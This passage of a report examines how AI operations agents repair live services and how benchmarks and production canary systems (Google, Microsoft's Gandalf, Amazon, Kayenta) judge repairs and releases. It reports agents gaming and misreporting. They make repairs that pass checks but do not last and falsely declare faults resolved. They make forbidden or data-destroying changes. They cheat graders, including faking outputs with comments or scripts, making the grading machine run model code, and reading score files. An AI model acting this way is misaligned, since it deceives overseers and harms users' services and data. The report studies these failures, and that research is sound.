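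This method works well on Kubernetes, which stores a description of how the system should look and continually adjusts the real system to match, so an undo only has to put the old description back. The undo restores only the objects that the agent changed, so it does not erase customers' new orders. But it is not exact in the theorem's sense either, because a restored Pod is a new Pod with the same description, and anything the old Pod held only in memory is lost.

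STRATUS also tries to stop bad commands before they run. It blocks certain types, such as deleting a namespace (a named section of a Kubernetes system and everything in it) or opening an interactive session. Where Kubernetes allows it, the agent first simulates a command to see whether it would work. Chen and colleagues report that with GPT-4o, 10.5% of the agent's commands would have made it hang without these restrictions.

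A log in the paper shows how undoing a failed repair can allow a later attempt to succeed. In the test, a hotel-booking application had lost its storage classes, the settings Kubernetes uses to create disk space for databases, and most of its Pods were failing. The repair agent created one of the missing classes but named a provider that did not exist on the test system. Kubernetes does not let anyone change the provider of an existing storage class, so this mistake would have blocked the correct repair. The undo agent deleted the faulty class. On the second attempt, the repair agent created all six classes with a working provider, and the application recovered.

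The second attempt also restarted Consul, a program that helps services find each other, although Consul was already running. The restart fixed nothing, but the agent committed it with the useful changes. A commit applies to the whole transaction, and the health checks do not test whether each command in it was necessary.

### The three health checks

After each repair attempt, STRATUS checks whether the alert that reported the failure has cleared, whether users' requests succeed without error codes in the 400s or 500s, and whether components such as Pods and volumes are healthy. The agent stops only if all these health checks pass.

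Chen and colleagues combine the three because each gives only a partial view. In one test, a service was running the wrong program file. All its Pods appeared healthy, but 115 of 117 simulated requests failed. The agent kept looking, found and replaced the file, and all 120 requests in the next check succeeded. By the rule of three, 120 successes exclude only error rates above about 2.5%. That is enough to confirm that a broken service works again, but it could miss a fault that affects one customer in a hundred.

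These checks differ from the rule in the theorem. In the hotel log, failed checks trigger the rollback, and no severity value appears. The checks are stricter about partial repairs. If a change lowers severity from 15 to 11 but some requests still fail, the theorem's rule would keep it, while STRATUS reverses it and tries again. The checks are looser about new alerts, because the first check covers only the alert that reported the original failure. A repair could clear that alert, set off two others and still pass, even though severity had risen. The theorem's guarantee therefore doesn't automatically apply to an agent that commits changes based on these checks.

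Emptying the shop's queue would also pass all three checks. The backlog alert clears, customers can still place orders, and every component is running.

The three checks could similarly miss data loss in the hotel repair. The databases had been waiting for disk space, and the repair gave them newly created volumes. None of the checks tests whether a database still contains what it held before the failure. This may not matter in a test application, but a real hotel's booking system could answer every request after such a repair and still have lost last week's reservations.

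### Results on two benchmarks

Chen and colleagues ran early tests of STRATUS with 2024 models on AIOpsLab and ITBench, two sets of problems in which an agent must repair a running application after a program injects faults into it. With GPT-4o, STRATUS solved 9 of 13 repair problems in AIOpsLab and 9 of 18 in ITBench. AIOpsLab's own agent solved 6 of 13 with the same model. ITBench's own agent had a success rate of 9.2%, a figure Chen and colleagues took from the benchmark's paper. With two weaker models, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.3, STRATUS solved only 3 of the 13 AIOpsLab problems.

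These figures define success narrowly. AIOpsLab counts a repair as successful if every service is up afterwards, according to *Incident-Arena* (2026), which introduces a later benchmark. Chen and colleagues describe ITBench as relying mainly on the absence of immediate alerts. Neither criterion would catch the loss of the shop's orders. Chen and colleagues report success rates, time, steps and cost, but not severity before and after each repair, so the results do not show how often the agent made a system worse or how often the rule prevented it.

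To find out what undo contributes, the researchers tested versions of STRATUS with parts removed (an ablation). One version could retry after a failed repair but had to continue from the state that repair left. Another had only one attempt.

| STRATUS with GPT-4o | AIOpsLab | ITBench |
|---|---|---|
| Undo and retry | 69.2% (9 of 13) | 50% (9 of 18) |
| Retry without undo | 23.1% (3 of 13) | 50% (9 of 18) |
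| No retry | 15.4% (2 of 13) | 11.1% (2 of 18) |

On AIOpsLab, retrying helped very little unless the agent could first undo its failed attempt. Chen and colleagues explain that failed repairs, such as the storage class with the wrong provider, leave the system in a worse state and make the next repair harder. STRATUS could retry up to nine times. It retried at least once in more than 80% of the problems and five or more times in over 30%. *SREGym*, by several of the same researchers, also credits undo and retry for STRATUS's high repair rate with a 2026 model.

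The sample is only 13 problems, however, so with 9 successes the 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from about 39% to 91%. If undo made no difference, a gap as large as 9 against 3 would arise by chance almost 5% of the time, according to Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small counts. The result also depends on the model's temperature, which controls how random its output is. The researchers got 69.2% at a temperature of 0, which they chose to make the results more repeatable. At four higher settings, success on the same problems ranged from 33.3% to 56.4%.

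As with repeated attempts at a release, each retry gives a bad repair another chance to pass the checks. If each bad repair has a 2% chance of passing, the chance that at least one of ten passes is about 18%. Undo removes the effects of repairs that the checks reject, but not the effects of a bad repair that they accept.

On ITBench, undo did not raise the success rate. Chen and colleagues attribute this partly to problems that the agent could solve by restarting Pods, and partly to mistakes that it could easily correct on the next attempt, such as a made-up name for a program version. They warn that without undo, side effects too minor to trigger an alert could build up over time. That is a good reason to undo failed attempts, because this reverses everything the agent did, including side effects that nobody noticed. Undo does not help with the side effects of a successful repair. If they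 trigger no alert, violate no agreement and disable no machine, they do not raise severity, so the agent commits them.

### Passing without a lasting repair

Eight of the agent's nine successes on ITBench exploited a weakness in the benchmark. The software that caused the faults targeted particular Pods. When the agent restarted a failing Pod, Kubernetes created a replacement that this software did not recognise, so the fault disappeared. The agent could therefore solve these problems by restarting failing Pods one at a time, without finding out what was wrong.

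Chen and colleagues point out that this strategy may not work on real faults that persist, such as wrong settings or defective hardware. A new Pod reads the same wrong setting as the old one and, if it runs on the same machine, uses the same defective disk.

The health checks were correct in these eight cases, because the fault was gone and the service worked. But it would be wrong to conclude that the agent can repair such failures outside the benchmark. *SREGym* tries to prevent that error by hiding the fault-causing software from the agent and by examining the state of the live system instead of its alerts.

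On a live service, the outcome depends on how quickly the fault returns after a restart. If a wrong setting causes errors again within seconds, the checks fail and the agent tries something else. A memory leak is harder to catch. In the hotel log, STRATUS waited five minutes before its final check, but a restarted copy of checkout would run for 200 minutes before running out of memory again. The checks would pass, the agent would commit, and the same alert would return a few hours later. The restart is still useful because it keeps the shop open while somebody looks for the leak. But if the agent treats each alert as a new problem, it will record a series of successful repairs, and nobody will have a reason to investigate.

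## Repair experiments with stricter checks

Chen and colleagues tested STRATUS on benchmarks that require little more than that services are running or alerts have cleared. Several benchmarks from 2026 also keep traffic running after the agent has finished, restart the repaired service, or check for damage in parts of the system that the agent had no reason to touch. In these tests, agents often restore the service but leave a repair that doesn't last, or harm something else in the process.

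### What counts as a repair

*Incident-Arena* compares the criteria of other benchmarks, including AIOpsLab and ITBench, with its own. *SREGym* has a separate check for each of its 90 problems to test whether the injected fault is gone and the system is healthy again. *Incident-Arena* also requires that the repair survive a restart, that the agent change only what the task permits, and that protected data remain intact.

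The shop's queue of 4,000 paid orders illustrates what each criterion accepts. Suppose one agent only empties the queue, while another repairs the slow packing program first.

| Benchmark | Accepts a repair if | Agent only empties the queue | Agent repairs the program, then empties the queue |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIOpsLab | every service is up | Passes | Passes |
| ITBench | the alert has cleared | Passes | Passes |
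| *SREGym* | the fault is gone and the system is healthy | Fails | Probably passes |
| *Incident-Arena* | service is normal, the repair lasts, and the agent stayed within its limits and kept protected data | Fails | Fails |

Emptying the queue loses the orders, whether or not the agent also repairs the packing program. A check for the fault itself catches an agent that only empties the queue, because the program is still slow. An agent that also repairs the program passes unless the check's author thought to count the orders.

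The benchmarks' overall scores can't show how much the stricter criteria matter. Agents repaired between 40.4% and 78.5% of the problems in *SREGym*, depending on the agent and the model, but *Incident-Arena* used different problems and newer models. A fair comparison would apply a simple check and a strict check to the same repairs.

### Two hidden gates

*Incident-Arena*, published in October 2026, consists of 20 tasks on three live applications: a workplace chat system modelled on Slack, the business software Frappe ERP and the online-shop platform Saleor. Each task injects one or more faults while simulated users keep sending requests. The agent can read metrics and logs, has a limited set of repair commands, and gets one hour. The researchers tested ten configurations, each a model combined with the software that lets it issue commands. They ran every configuration three times per task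 at each of its reasoning settings, for a total of 3,000 trials.

An agent finishes by declaring the repair complete. This effectively commits its changes, since nothing reverses them afterwards. The test software then stops the agent and applies two checks, or gates, that the agent cannot see.

The outcome gate measures the share of useful work that gets through, the delay and the error rate during 180 seconds of fresh traffic. The researchers set the limits by measuring each application while it was healthy, before any agent touched it.

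The safety gate tests whether the repair holds and whether the agent caused harm. It restarts the affected service, or repeats the event that triggered the fault, and confirms that the corrected setting is still in place. It also confirms that the agent made only permitted changes and that protected data and safeguards are intact. The gate is designed to reject shortcuts such as emptying a queue, granting overly broad permissions or turning off traffic.

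A trial passes only if it passes both gates, and missing evidence counts as a failure. For every task, the researchers confirmed that a scripted reference repair passes and that doing nothing fails. This rules out a check that accepts or rejects everything, but a single reference repair can't show that every other good repair would pass.

Three minutes is still a short time to observe traffic, so a repair that introduced a slow memory leak like the one in the earlier example could pass both gates.

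According to the abstract of *Incident-Arena*, the best configuration passed 64.3% of its trials. In the paper's task-by-task results, however, the leading model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, passed only 36 of 60 trials (60%) at its second-highest reasoning setting. Across all settings, Astra passed 59% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 passed 54%. The weakest of the ten configurations passed about 26%.

Success depended heavily on the task. If Astra had the same 59% chance on every task, it would pass three trials in a row about 21% of the time. The measured figure was 41%, because Astra repaired some faults nearly every time and others never. A single success rate would be a poor guide to whether the shop could trust Astra with a particular fault.

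### Complete repairs that still failed

Each task's reference repair is a short list of actions. Agents issued every action on the list in 1,638 of the 2,967 trials with a usable record of actions. Only 966 of those 1,638 trials (59%) passed. The other 672 included 340 that failed only the outcome gate and 329 that failed a safety check.

In the 340 trials that failed only on outcome, the agent had made the right repair but stopped before the system recovered. Sometimes a queue was still draining or a restart was in progress. More often, the fault had left damage that the listed actions alone did not remove, such as a backlog or duplicate records. Most of these systems did not return to normal within the three graded minutes.

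Rolling back would have been the wrong response to these failures. If an automatic loop had applied the outcome gate and reversed the agent's changes, the original fault would have returned, and the damage it had already caused would have remained. The system needed further repair, which a loop that can only commit or roll back cannot provide.

In the 329 trials that failed a safety check, agents typically spoiled a repair they had already made. In 145 of them, the agent moved a maintenance window to a time that was still unsafe. In 38, it corrected the limit on database connections and then raised it past the permitted ceiling, much like the error with checkout's limit in the shop's case.

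The trials in which agents waited longest before declaring success went worst, so these results don't clearly support longer waits. The table covers trials in which the agent had issued the full repair.

| What the agent did after the full repair | Trials | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| Made no further change | 638 | 69.6% |
| Made further changes | 931 | 53.0% |
| Declared within 2 minutes | 441 | 71.7% |
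| Declared after 2 to 10 minutes | 782 | 59.9% |
| Declared after 10 minutes or more | 143 | 18.6% |

Task difficulty does not fully explain why slower agents did worse. On eleven of the twelve tasks with enough data, agents that declared the repair complete within two minutes did better than agents that took five minutes or more, by 20 percentage points on average. The researchers advise agents to verify the service under load and otherwise leave the repair alone. However, agents have reason to stop once they see the service recover and to continue while they still see errors, so some of the long delays may have been a result of failing repairs rather than the cause.

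Agents also often failed to recognize that a repair was incomplete. In 595 trials on the twelve tasks with more than one fault, the agent issued only some of the necessary actions. It declared the repair complete in 549 of these trials, but only 15 of the 595 passed.

One extra experiment used a modified task in which an outside process reapplied a database fault about once a second, so no repair could last. In 11 of 17 trials, the agent reported that it had resolved the fault. Each time, it had tested the database with a write that succeeded just before the fault returned. The outcome gate failed all 11. On the unmodified task, all 17 agents repaired the fault and reported it correctly, so the false reports came from the brief test and not from a general habit of claiming success.

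More reasoning made little difference to the pass rate. Eight of the ten configurations offered the same five reasoning settings, and their combined pass rate rose from 39.2% at the lowest setting to 43.8% at the highest. The 95% interval for that gain runs from −4.8 to +13.8 percentage points, so the true effect could be zero. The average cost of a trial rose from $1.46 to $3.38. Extra reasoning appeared to help on tasks with several faults, where the pass rate rose by 9.7 points, but the rate fell by 3.1 points on tasks with one fault. The researchers' explanation is that agents with more time to think still stop working when the alarm stops.

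### How the other repairs failed

*Incident-Arena* sorts 1,948 failures by cause, but its results for the two gates add up to only 1,861. A failure can have several causes, so the counts in the table add up to much more than either total.

| What went wrong | Failures |
|---|---|
| The fault, or damage it had caused, was still there | 809 |
| The repair did not last through a restart or the next trigger | 782 |
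| The agent declared the repair complete too early | 756 |
| The agent changed something the task did not permit | 448 |
| The agent ran out of time or steps without declaring | 317 |

The 782 repairs that did not last are the clearest case for a stricter check, because each change was still in place when the agent declared success. An agent can cause this kind of failure by changing a setting only in the running program. The service works until it restarts and reads the old value from its settings file, so a health check that ends before the restart would pass.

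The agent made a change that the task did not permit in 448 trials, and 439 of these have a record of which setting it changed. In 261 of the 439, the setting belonged to a different part of the system from the fault. In another 51, the agent changed protected settings of the database server, which other services may share. In 57, the agent changed the right setting but went past its limit.

In these 448 trials the agent broke a rule, but it did not necessarily cause harm. The researchers decided in advance what an agent could change, and some of the forbidden changes may have had no bad effect. Such a rule is still useful on a live service because nobody has to predict which metric would show the damage, but it also blocks some acceptable repairs. In the shop's case, it would have stopped the agent if the owners had capped checkout's connections.

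The causes of failure also differed between configurations. When each failure is assigned to one cause, forbidden changes account for about 9% of GPT-6 Astra's failures and about 31% of those of Grok 4.7, a model from xAI. Astra more often ran out of time, which caused about 32% of its failures. This experiment can't separate the model's contribution from that of the software around it.

### Damage to something else

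A repair can fix one fault and still break another part of the system. *InfraBench* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) re-created an incident at a university computing centre that shares research data through a group of linked servers. Staff had rebuilt one server, and its new identity did not match the record in the group's registry. This mismatch blocked requests for data. Some agents corrected it but made another server unreachable, so the data still could not get through.

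A check limited to the registry would have passed these repairs. The benchmark detected the damage because it also requested data from start to finish, as a user would. Other agents stopped before the repair because they saw that the registry listed the server as "approved" and did not compare the identity keys behind that label.

Gao and colleagues tested 18 configurations on the benchmark's 12 tasks, with three attempts per task. Agents passed 91.5% of the checks on whether the system worked again, 80.9% of those on whether the repair would last, and 38.9% of those on whether they had cleaned up afterwards. These percentages come from different sets of checks on different tasks, so they do not show how many working repairs later failed. All of the cleanup checks come from two tasks, including the data-sharing incident, which nearly every agent left marked as still open.

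Agents also did damage while diagnosing the problem. In one task, the agent had to recover a database from its write-ahead log, a file of recent changes not yet merged into the main database file. Opening the database can trigger the merge and discard the data needed for recovery. In 13 of the 18 configurations, the agent made this mistake at least once.

The STRATUS proof assumes that agents which only observe the system do not affect its severity. But the database task shows that a diagnostic command can change the system. A rollback loop that saves a copy only before commands it recognises as changes would have nothing to restore in this case. The severity score might not rise either, because there is unlikely to be an alert for lost log entries.

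Gao and colleagues found that some agents destroyed data more directly, by deleting the live data on a node of a distributed database, or wiping the node, to make it rejoin the others. A simple health check would pass once the node rejoined, but that would not prove that the original data had survived.

Human administrators seem able to avoid most of this damage. DBA-Bench, a 2026 benchmark by Junming Chen and colleagues (a different group from the STRATUS team), tests repairs on live PostgreSQL databases. *Incident-Arena* cites its main result, that human administrators safely repaired 93.4% of the scenarios while the best automated baseline managed 17.9%. With 106 tasks, that is 99 safe repairs against 19. Since skilled people could safely repair nearly all of the scenarios, impossible tasks don't explain the low automated score. Agents newer than the systems DBA-Bench tested may do better.

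### Actions that repaired nothing

The experiments so far give an agent one incident at a time. In *SRE-Marathon*, about 60 faults arrive over an hour, and on average around six are active at once. The test software starts the agent every two minutes and gives it 110 seconds to read the alerts and act. Each fault disappears by itself after four to twelve minutes.

The benchmark counts a repair only if the agent acted on the affected part of the system and the fault's symptom disappeared and did not return for as long as the fault would have lasted. If no symptom had appeared, the repair counts only if the agent corrected the faulty item itself. None of the ten methods repaired more than 2.4% of the faults.

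Most of the agents usually acted on the right service, but they applied the wrong remedy. An agent called ReAct, which alternates between reasoning and issuing commands, took 46 actions over three runs with the model Kimi K2.5, 44 of them on faults that nobody repaired. OpenSRE, an open-source operations agent, took 30 actions, 28 of them on such faults.

Runbook, a fixed script that uses no AI model, had a similar problem. It looks up each alert in a table and performs the listed action, such as a restart or a rollback. Only 4 of its 179 actions reached a fault that was later repaired. Runbook marks an incident as resolved once its action succeeds, which apparently means only that the command ran. This is about the weakest health check possible, and it would have recorded a long series of successes.

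The counts somewhat understate the number of useful actions because they match an action to a fault only if both involve the same service. An agent can sometimes fix a fault by acting on a neighbouring service, and the benchmark credited several such repairs.

In some runs, users fared worse with an agent than without one. *SRE-Marathon* counts a user request as degraded if it failed or took more than 2.5 seconds. When Kimi K2.5 made one plan every two minutes from recent logs and other monitoring data, there were 50% more degraded requests than with no agent. With GPT-5.6 Luna, the same method led to 6.5% fewer. Each application had only one run without an agent, so chance may explain part of these differences. Even so, an operator can't assume that an agent's failed repairs are harmless.

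The heavy load and the short lifetime of the faults also made the test unusually hard. In shorter runs with only five faults, all of which lasted until the end, ReAct repaired half of them. Both models were inexpensive, and stronger models might repair more. The result that applies best to other settings is that finding the right service did not guarantee the right repair. *Incident-Arena* reports a similar result for R2Act, a 2026 benchmark by Jiaxing Qi and colleagues, in which between 39.5% and 62.0% of correctly diagnosed incidents still received an invalid recovery action.

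### Checks passed without doing the work

A stricter check helps only if an agent cannot satisfy it without making the repair. Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, told three AI models to look for such shortcuts in 1,860 tasks from five benchmarks. The models, which could not see the checks' code, found at least one shortcut in 409 tasks (22%). Because they were told to look, this figure shows how many checks an agent could cheat, not how often agents cheat unprompted. The tasks also cover general command-line work, not only repairs of live services.

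Several of the shortcuts would work just as well against a health check:

- One task required a setting that makes a service wait for a disk when the computer starts. The check searched the settings file for the required text, so the agent added it as a comment, a line that the software ignores. The service still did not wait for the disk.
- Another task required a program that copies a disk image. The agent replaced the copying with a hard link, which is a second name for the same file. The check compared the two files byte by byte and found them identical, although no separate copy existed.
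- A third task required a virtual display with three screen sizes. The agent replaced the program that reports screen sizes with a script that printed the three expected lines.
- A disk-monitoring script was supposed to read diagnostic data. The agent's version ignored the data and reported each disk's health from its name, such as "healthy_ssd" or "failing_hdd".

The hard link would be especially dangerous in a rollback loop. If the loop saved the old state as a hard link and then modified the file in place, the "copy" would change too, and the rollback would restore the damaged version. A byte-by-byte comparison right after the save would miss this problem, but a test that changed the original and confirmed that the copy stayed the same would catch it.

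Each of these checks looks at a sign of the work instead of its effect. *Incident-Arena* reduces this weakness by restarting the service and sending it new requests. But agents can also attack the checking software. When the researchers left out some instructions on how to submit a repair during the development of *Incident-Arena*, Claude Opus 5 sent a message that made the grading machine run the model's code, instead of completing the task. In the tests by Gao and colleagues, one configuration ran the grading script and read the files that held the scores, and another downloaded the published solution.

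Four AI models judged the records of the final trials of *Incident-Arena*, and the share they classed as deliberate attempts to pass the checks without the intended repair ranged from zero to 3.2%. The models agreed poorly on which trials were suspicious, so these figures are weak evidence of how often agents cheated.

Zeng and colleagues also tested a way to strengthen checks automatically. They moved the checking software to a separate machine, where it receives only the agent's finished work. A single AI model, GPT-5.6 Luna, then alternated between searching for shortcuts and changing the check to block each one it found. On 102 tasks, the success rate of Claude Opus 5's shortcut attempts fell from 69.9% to 12.1%. But when the attacking model could read the check's code, it still succeeded in 63.1% of attempts, down from 99.3%. An operations agent with broad access to a company's systems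 may well be able to read the rules of its own health checks.

Here too, tightening a check can cause false alarms. The procedure therefore accepts a change to a check only after an automatic review, a rerun of known good solutions, and a new, honest solution of the task by a model. Honest attempts by Claude Opus 5 passed 91.2% of the time with these precautions and 71.2% without them, compared with 93.1% originally. In one task, a stricter check accepted all 11 known solutions but rejected a new, valid one because the check didn't collect a file that the solution needed.

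### How many of these repairs would a simpler check have passed?

None of these studies judged the same repairs by both a typical health check, such as whether the alert had cleared, and a stricter standard. *Incident-Arena* comes closest with its two gates. The repair passed the outcome gate in 2,129 of the 3,000 trials, but in 990 of those (47%) it then failed the safety gate. A loop that measured only error rates, delay and completed work for three minutes would have committed all 990.

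Some tasks were far worse than this average. In one, the chat system could not send messages because of faults in the database connection limit and the membership permissions. All 150 repairs passed the outcome gate, but 135 failed the safety gate. More traffic of the same kind would probably not have exposed the unsafe repairs, because the service worked normally throughout the outcome gate's measurements.

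There are reasons to be cautious about the figure of 990. The same set of results shows only 246 trials that failed the outcome gate alone, while the analysis of complete repairs gives 340, and the two numbers can't both be right under the same grading. Some of the 990 may also have broken a rule without causing harm. The outcome gate is already stricter than many health checks because it compares several measures with those of a healthy system. A test of whether the alert had cleared might have passed more bad repairs, but the experiment does not show how many.

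A study by You Wang and colleagues, which *Incident-Arena* cites, makes a more direct comparison using SWE-bench, a benchmark in which agents fix bugs. It found that 7.8% of all patches count as correct even though they fail the developers' own tests. That percentage does not apply to live services, but operators could use the same method by saving the result of their usual health check for each repair and then applying a stricter check to the same system.

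The failure rates do not carry over to real companies either. *Incident-Arena* uses tasks chosen to target known weaknesses of leading models, and all of its faults were deliberately injected. Thirteen of the 20 tasks use the same chat system. The benchmark also has no task in which the correct response is to do nothing, so it cannot measure how often an agent damages a healthy system after a misleading alert.

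Three trials per setting are too few to show that an agent is reliable on any one task. An agent that passes all three could still fail that task more often than it succeeds, because the 95% confidence bound excludes only success rates below about 37%. Even with the trials for all settings combined, the margins are wide because the results depend on which tasks were chosen. The 95% interval is 43% to 74% for GPT-6 Astra and 39% to 69% for Claude Opus 5.5, so the results do not show which is better at repair.

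## Automatic rollback of software releases in production

Large companies have run automatic health checks on real releases for years, on far more changes than any benchmark covers. By 2018, Google's Canary Analysis Service was evaluating hundreds of thousands of changes a day, according to Davidovič and Beyer. The published evaluations examine the releases that a check stopped but don't sample those it approved, so they are better evidence about false alarms than about faulty releases that passed.

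### Google's Canary Analysis Service

The service does only the checking. A rollout tool first installs the change on part of a live system, then sends the service two lists of processes or machines, one for the canary group and one for a control group from the rest of the system. Each entry has a time range, because data from before a machine received the change describe the old version.

For each metric, the Canary Analysis Service runs the same query on the canary and control groups, and a statistical test compares the results to produce a pass or a fail. One check fails if the canary's crash rate is significantly higher than the control's. Another fails if the two groups load data sets of different sizes into memory.

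The Canary Analysis Service returns an overall verdict of PASS, FAIL or NONE, and the rollout tool then continues, rolls back or alerts a person. The service never changes a live system itself, so it can work with all of Google's major rollout tools, which install different things, such as programs, settings and data sets. It doesn't return a confidence score, because each tool would need its own rule for acting on the score.

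If a service's owners choose no tests, the Canary Analysis Service may run dozens. To decide which failures to ignore as typical of the program, it calculates a version of this ratio for each test, giving more weight to recent and similar releases:

passes ÷ (passes + fails + missing verdicts)

The service ignores a failure if the test's ratio is at or below a set minimum. This keeps a naturally erratic metric from blocking every release. But the formula treats missing verdicts like failures, so gaps in the data can also make the service ignore failures. Suppose the minimum is 90% and a test has 85 passes, 5 fails and 10 missing verdicts, all with equal weight. The ratio is 85%, so the service ignores the next failure. If the formula left out the missing verdicts, the ratio would be 94% and the failure would count.

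### Microsoft's Gandalf

Microsoft's Azure cloud has a further problem, which is to work out which of many releases caused a fault. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Gandalf*, report that Azure started more than 300 releases a day, and that about 45% of its clusters (groups of machines) received several in one day. They describe a service, also named Gandalf, that reads performance data, failures such as crashes and restarts, and records of which version reached which machine and when. It then works through these steps:

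1. **Identify the fault.** An error code such as 500 can have many causes. Gandalf therefore removes details such as customer numbers from error messages and groups similar messages into one type of fault.
2. **Find an unusual rise.** It forecasts the hourly count of each type from the past 30 days, and flags a count more than four standard deviations from the forecast.
3. **Compare the timing.** A fault on a machine counts as a vote against every release that reached the machine before the fault, and as a veto for every release that arrived afterwards.
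4. **Compare the location.** Gandalf divides the number of machines that showed the fault during a release by the number that showed it at all. If the result is too low (below 80% in the evaluation), the release is no longer a suspect.
5. **Choose a release.** The suspect with the highest timing score is the likely cause, with a discount for older releases.
6. **Judge the harm.** A statistical model weighs how many clusters, machines and customers the fault affects. Microsoft trained it on past releases, with feedback from the teams responsible.

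The timing score in step 3 is:

S = Σ wᵢ · log((Pᵢ − B + 1) / (B + 1))

Pᵢ is the number of votes within one of four periods after the release: 1 hour, 24 hours, 72 hours and the whole time since. The weights wᵢ are 8, 4, 2 and 1. B is the number of vetoes from the 72 hours before the release, and a period counts only if Pᵢ is greater than B. If 40 faults occur in the first hour and there are no vetoes, all four periods count and the score is 15 × log 41, or about 56. If they occur on the third day instead, only the last two periods count and the score is about 11. Gandalf can still attribute late faults to a release, but a more recent release can easily score higher.

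Gandalf's fast analysis runs every five minutes on faults from the hour before and the hour after installation, and reaches a decision in about five minutes. Its slow analysis runs hourly on 30 days of data and takes about three hours. In one case, machines crashed 24 to 72 hours after an update to their networking software because the update had skipped one version of the hardware. Gandalf identified the update as the cause, although many other releases were under way on the same clusters.

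If either analysis produces a "no-go" decision, the release software stops the rollout and the responsible team receives a ticket with the evidence. But machines that already have the new version keep it until the release manager rolls it back.

### What Gandalf's recall measures

Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, and recall is the share of bad releases that the check catches. For the control plane, the software that handles requests such as creating a virtual machine, Li and colleagues report 94.9% precision and 99.8% recall in 2018. Gandalf evaluated more than 1,200 releases, each to one region. It filed 39 tickets, 2 of which were false alarms, and approved the other releases, 2 of which were faulty.

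These counts give a precision of 37 ÷ 39, or 94.9%, as published. Recall by the usual definition is 37 ÷ (37 + 2), which is also 94.9%, not the published 99.8%. The researchers probably calculated the share of approved releases with no known fault, which is about 1,159 of 1,161, or 99.8%. A check that approved every release would score almost 97% on that measure, although its recall would be zero.

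For the data plane, the software on the machines that run customers' programs, the paper reports that Gandalf caught 155 critical failures, with 92.4% precision and 100% recall. Here, 100% recall means that no bad release caused an outage in the most serious categories, Sev0 to Sev2. A release that slowed down a few customers' machines could pass without lowering this figure. The paper also claims that Gandalf blocked 99.2% of bad releases before they reached production, but this is a share of the suspicious releases it blocked, so it leaves out any it missed.

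Microsoft learned which releases were bad from the teams that investigated tickets and from problems that surfaced later. Both sources can be wrong. One team dismissed an alarm as unrelated to its release, and the release manager overrode Gandalf's stop. The team investigated only after Gandalf stopped the release again at the next stage, and found that the alarm had been right. In another case, a faulty update deleted a folder without causing immediate errors. A customer's later update needed the folder and failed, so Gandalf attributed the failure to the later update.

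A bad release counts as a miss only once someone has traced a problem back to it. If the approved releases included 10 undiscovered bad ones, true recall would be 37 ÷ 49, or about 76%. With 40, it would be about 47%. The published numbers would be the same in both cases.

Such tracing can be incomplete even in a project that keeps careful records. *RippleGUItester* (2026) examined 97,347 code changes to the web browser Firefox and found that 12.2% had introduced bugs despite tests and code review. The researchers call this a conservative estimate because some bugs remain undetected and others have no recorded link to the change that caused them. The figure includes minor bugs, so it isn't comparable with Azure's rate of faulty releases.

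Li and colleagues describe no audit of approved releases, but one could limit the uncertainty. If engineers examined 300 randomly chosen Gandalf approvals and found no harm, the rate of bad approvals would be below about 1% by the rule of three. That would mean at most about 12 undiscovered bad releases and a recall of at least about 73%. The audit would still miss any harm that the engineers did not know how to look for.

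Google's team also struggled to measure what its service prevented. It considered letting some failed releases through as an experiment, but expected no clear result because so many factors affect the size of an outage. Instead, it read reports on large outages to find those that the service could have prevented. This method finds only the false passes that led to a large outage. Davidovič and Beyer also report noticeably more serious outages among groups that did not use the service, although those groups may have differed in other ways.

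### Amazon's staged releases

Amazon relies more on alarms and long waits. In an article from June 2020, which AWS (2021) reprinted in comments to the US standards agency NIST, Clare Liguori describes a typical release:

1. In each region or part of a region, the new version first runs on "one box", such as a single container, with at most 10% of the requests. The wait is at least an hour.
2. The first region is one with few requests, which limits the harm from a bad release. After the release has spread through the region, the wait is at least 12 hours.
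3. The second region is a busy one, where customers are likely to use all of the new code. Larger groups of regions follow, with a wait of at least two to four hours after each.

A release normally takes four or five working days to reach every region. It may also have to receive a minimum amount of traffic before it proceeds further, such as 100 requests to a particular function. By the rule of three, 100 requests without an error exclude only error rates above about 3%, so this minimum mainly confirms that the new code has run.

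During the release and the waits, the release software monitors an alarm that combines the error rates, delays and machine health of all the team's services with the results of test requests. If any part of the alarm fires, the software rolls back every release the team has in progress in that region. It therefore doesn't need to work out which release caused the problem, but it also reverses harmless ones. The one box also has its own alarms, for the same reason that a canary needs separate figures.

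In the shop's case, an alarm on invoicing would reverse checkout's new connection limit if the same team ran both services. If another team ran invoicing, the combined alarm would not include invoicing's alarm. Meta's health checker addresses this gap by searching past data for services whose metrics tend to move together. When one of these services changes, the checker also runs the checks of the services that *Making Deployments Safe at Meta* calls critical dependencies.

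### Netflix's scoring method in Kayenta

Google's *Introducing Kayenta* presents Kayenta as an open-source successor to Netflix's internal canary system. Google and Netflix built Kayenta together, and it works with the release tool Spinnaker. Spinnaker's *Best practices for configuring canary* recommends comparing the canary with a fresh copy of the old version started at the same time, because a program that has run for days may have a fuller cache and respond faster.

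Spinnaker's default method for judging canaries comes from Netflix. *How canary judgment works*, from Spinnaker, explains that the method applies a Mann-Whitney test, which compares two sets of measurements without assuming a normal distribution, and marks a metric as worse only with 98% confidence. The score for a group of metrics is the percentage that pass, and the overall score is a weighted average of the group scores.

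Spinnaker suggests a pass mark of 95. With 20 metrics in one group, a canary can fail one of them and still score 95 and pass. If the failed metric is the error rate, passing the canary could be a serious mistake. Owners can prevent this by marking the metric as critical, so that a large enough deterioration sets the whole score to zero.

### Missing data, short windows and weak signals

The designs respond differently when data are missing:

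| System | What happens when data are missing |
|---|---|
| Canary Analysis Service | Returns NONE if its data source is unavailable, and the rollout tool decides what to do |
| Gandalf | Can approve the release, because a fault that is not in the logs casts no vote |
| Amazon | Can roll back if requests suddenly drop to zero, and can extend the wait until enough requests arrive |
| Kayenta, by default | Leaves the metric out of the score, but fails the canary if half or more of the metrics have no data |

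One of Gandalf's two known misses on the control plane came from incomplete logs. Kayenta can also pass a canary on partial data. If four of ten metrics have no data and the other six pass, the canary scores 100. *ICAN-Deploy* (2026), which presents a design for updating robots and other AI systems with physical bodies, includes a test that requires the software to promote a canary that received no traffic during its observation window.

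A new check has no history either, so Google's service first looks for earlier releases it can run the check on. If it finds none, it is as lenient as possible.

The windows also differ in length. The shop's memory leak crashes checkout after 200 minutes. Google's five-minute minimum would end long before the crash, and Spinnaker's suggested three hours would end 20 minutes before it, although comparing memory use might reveal the leak sooner. Amazon's 12-hour wait and Gandalf's slow analysis would both include the crash.

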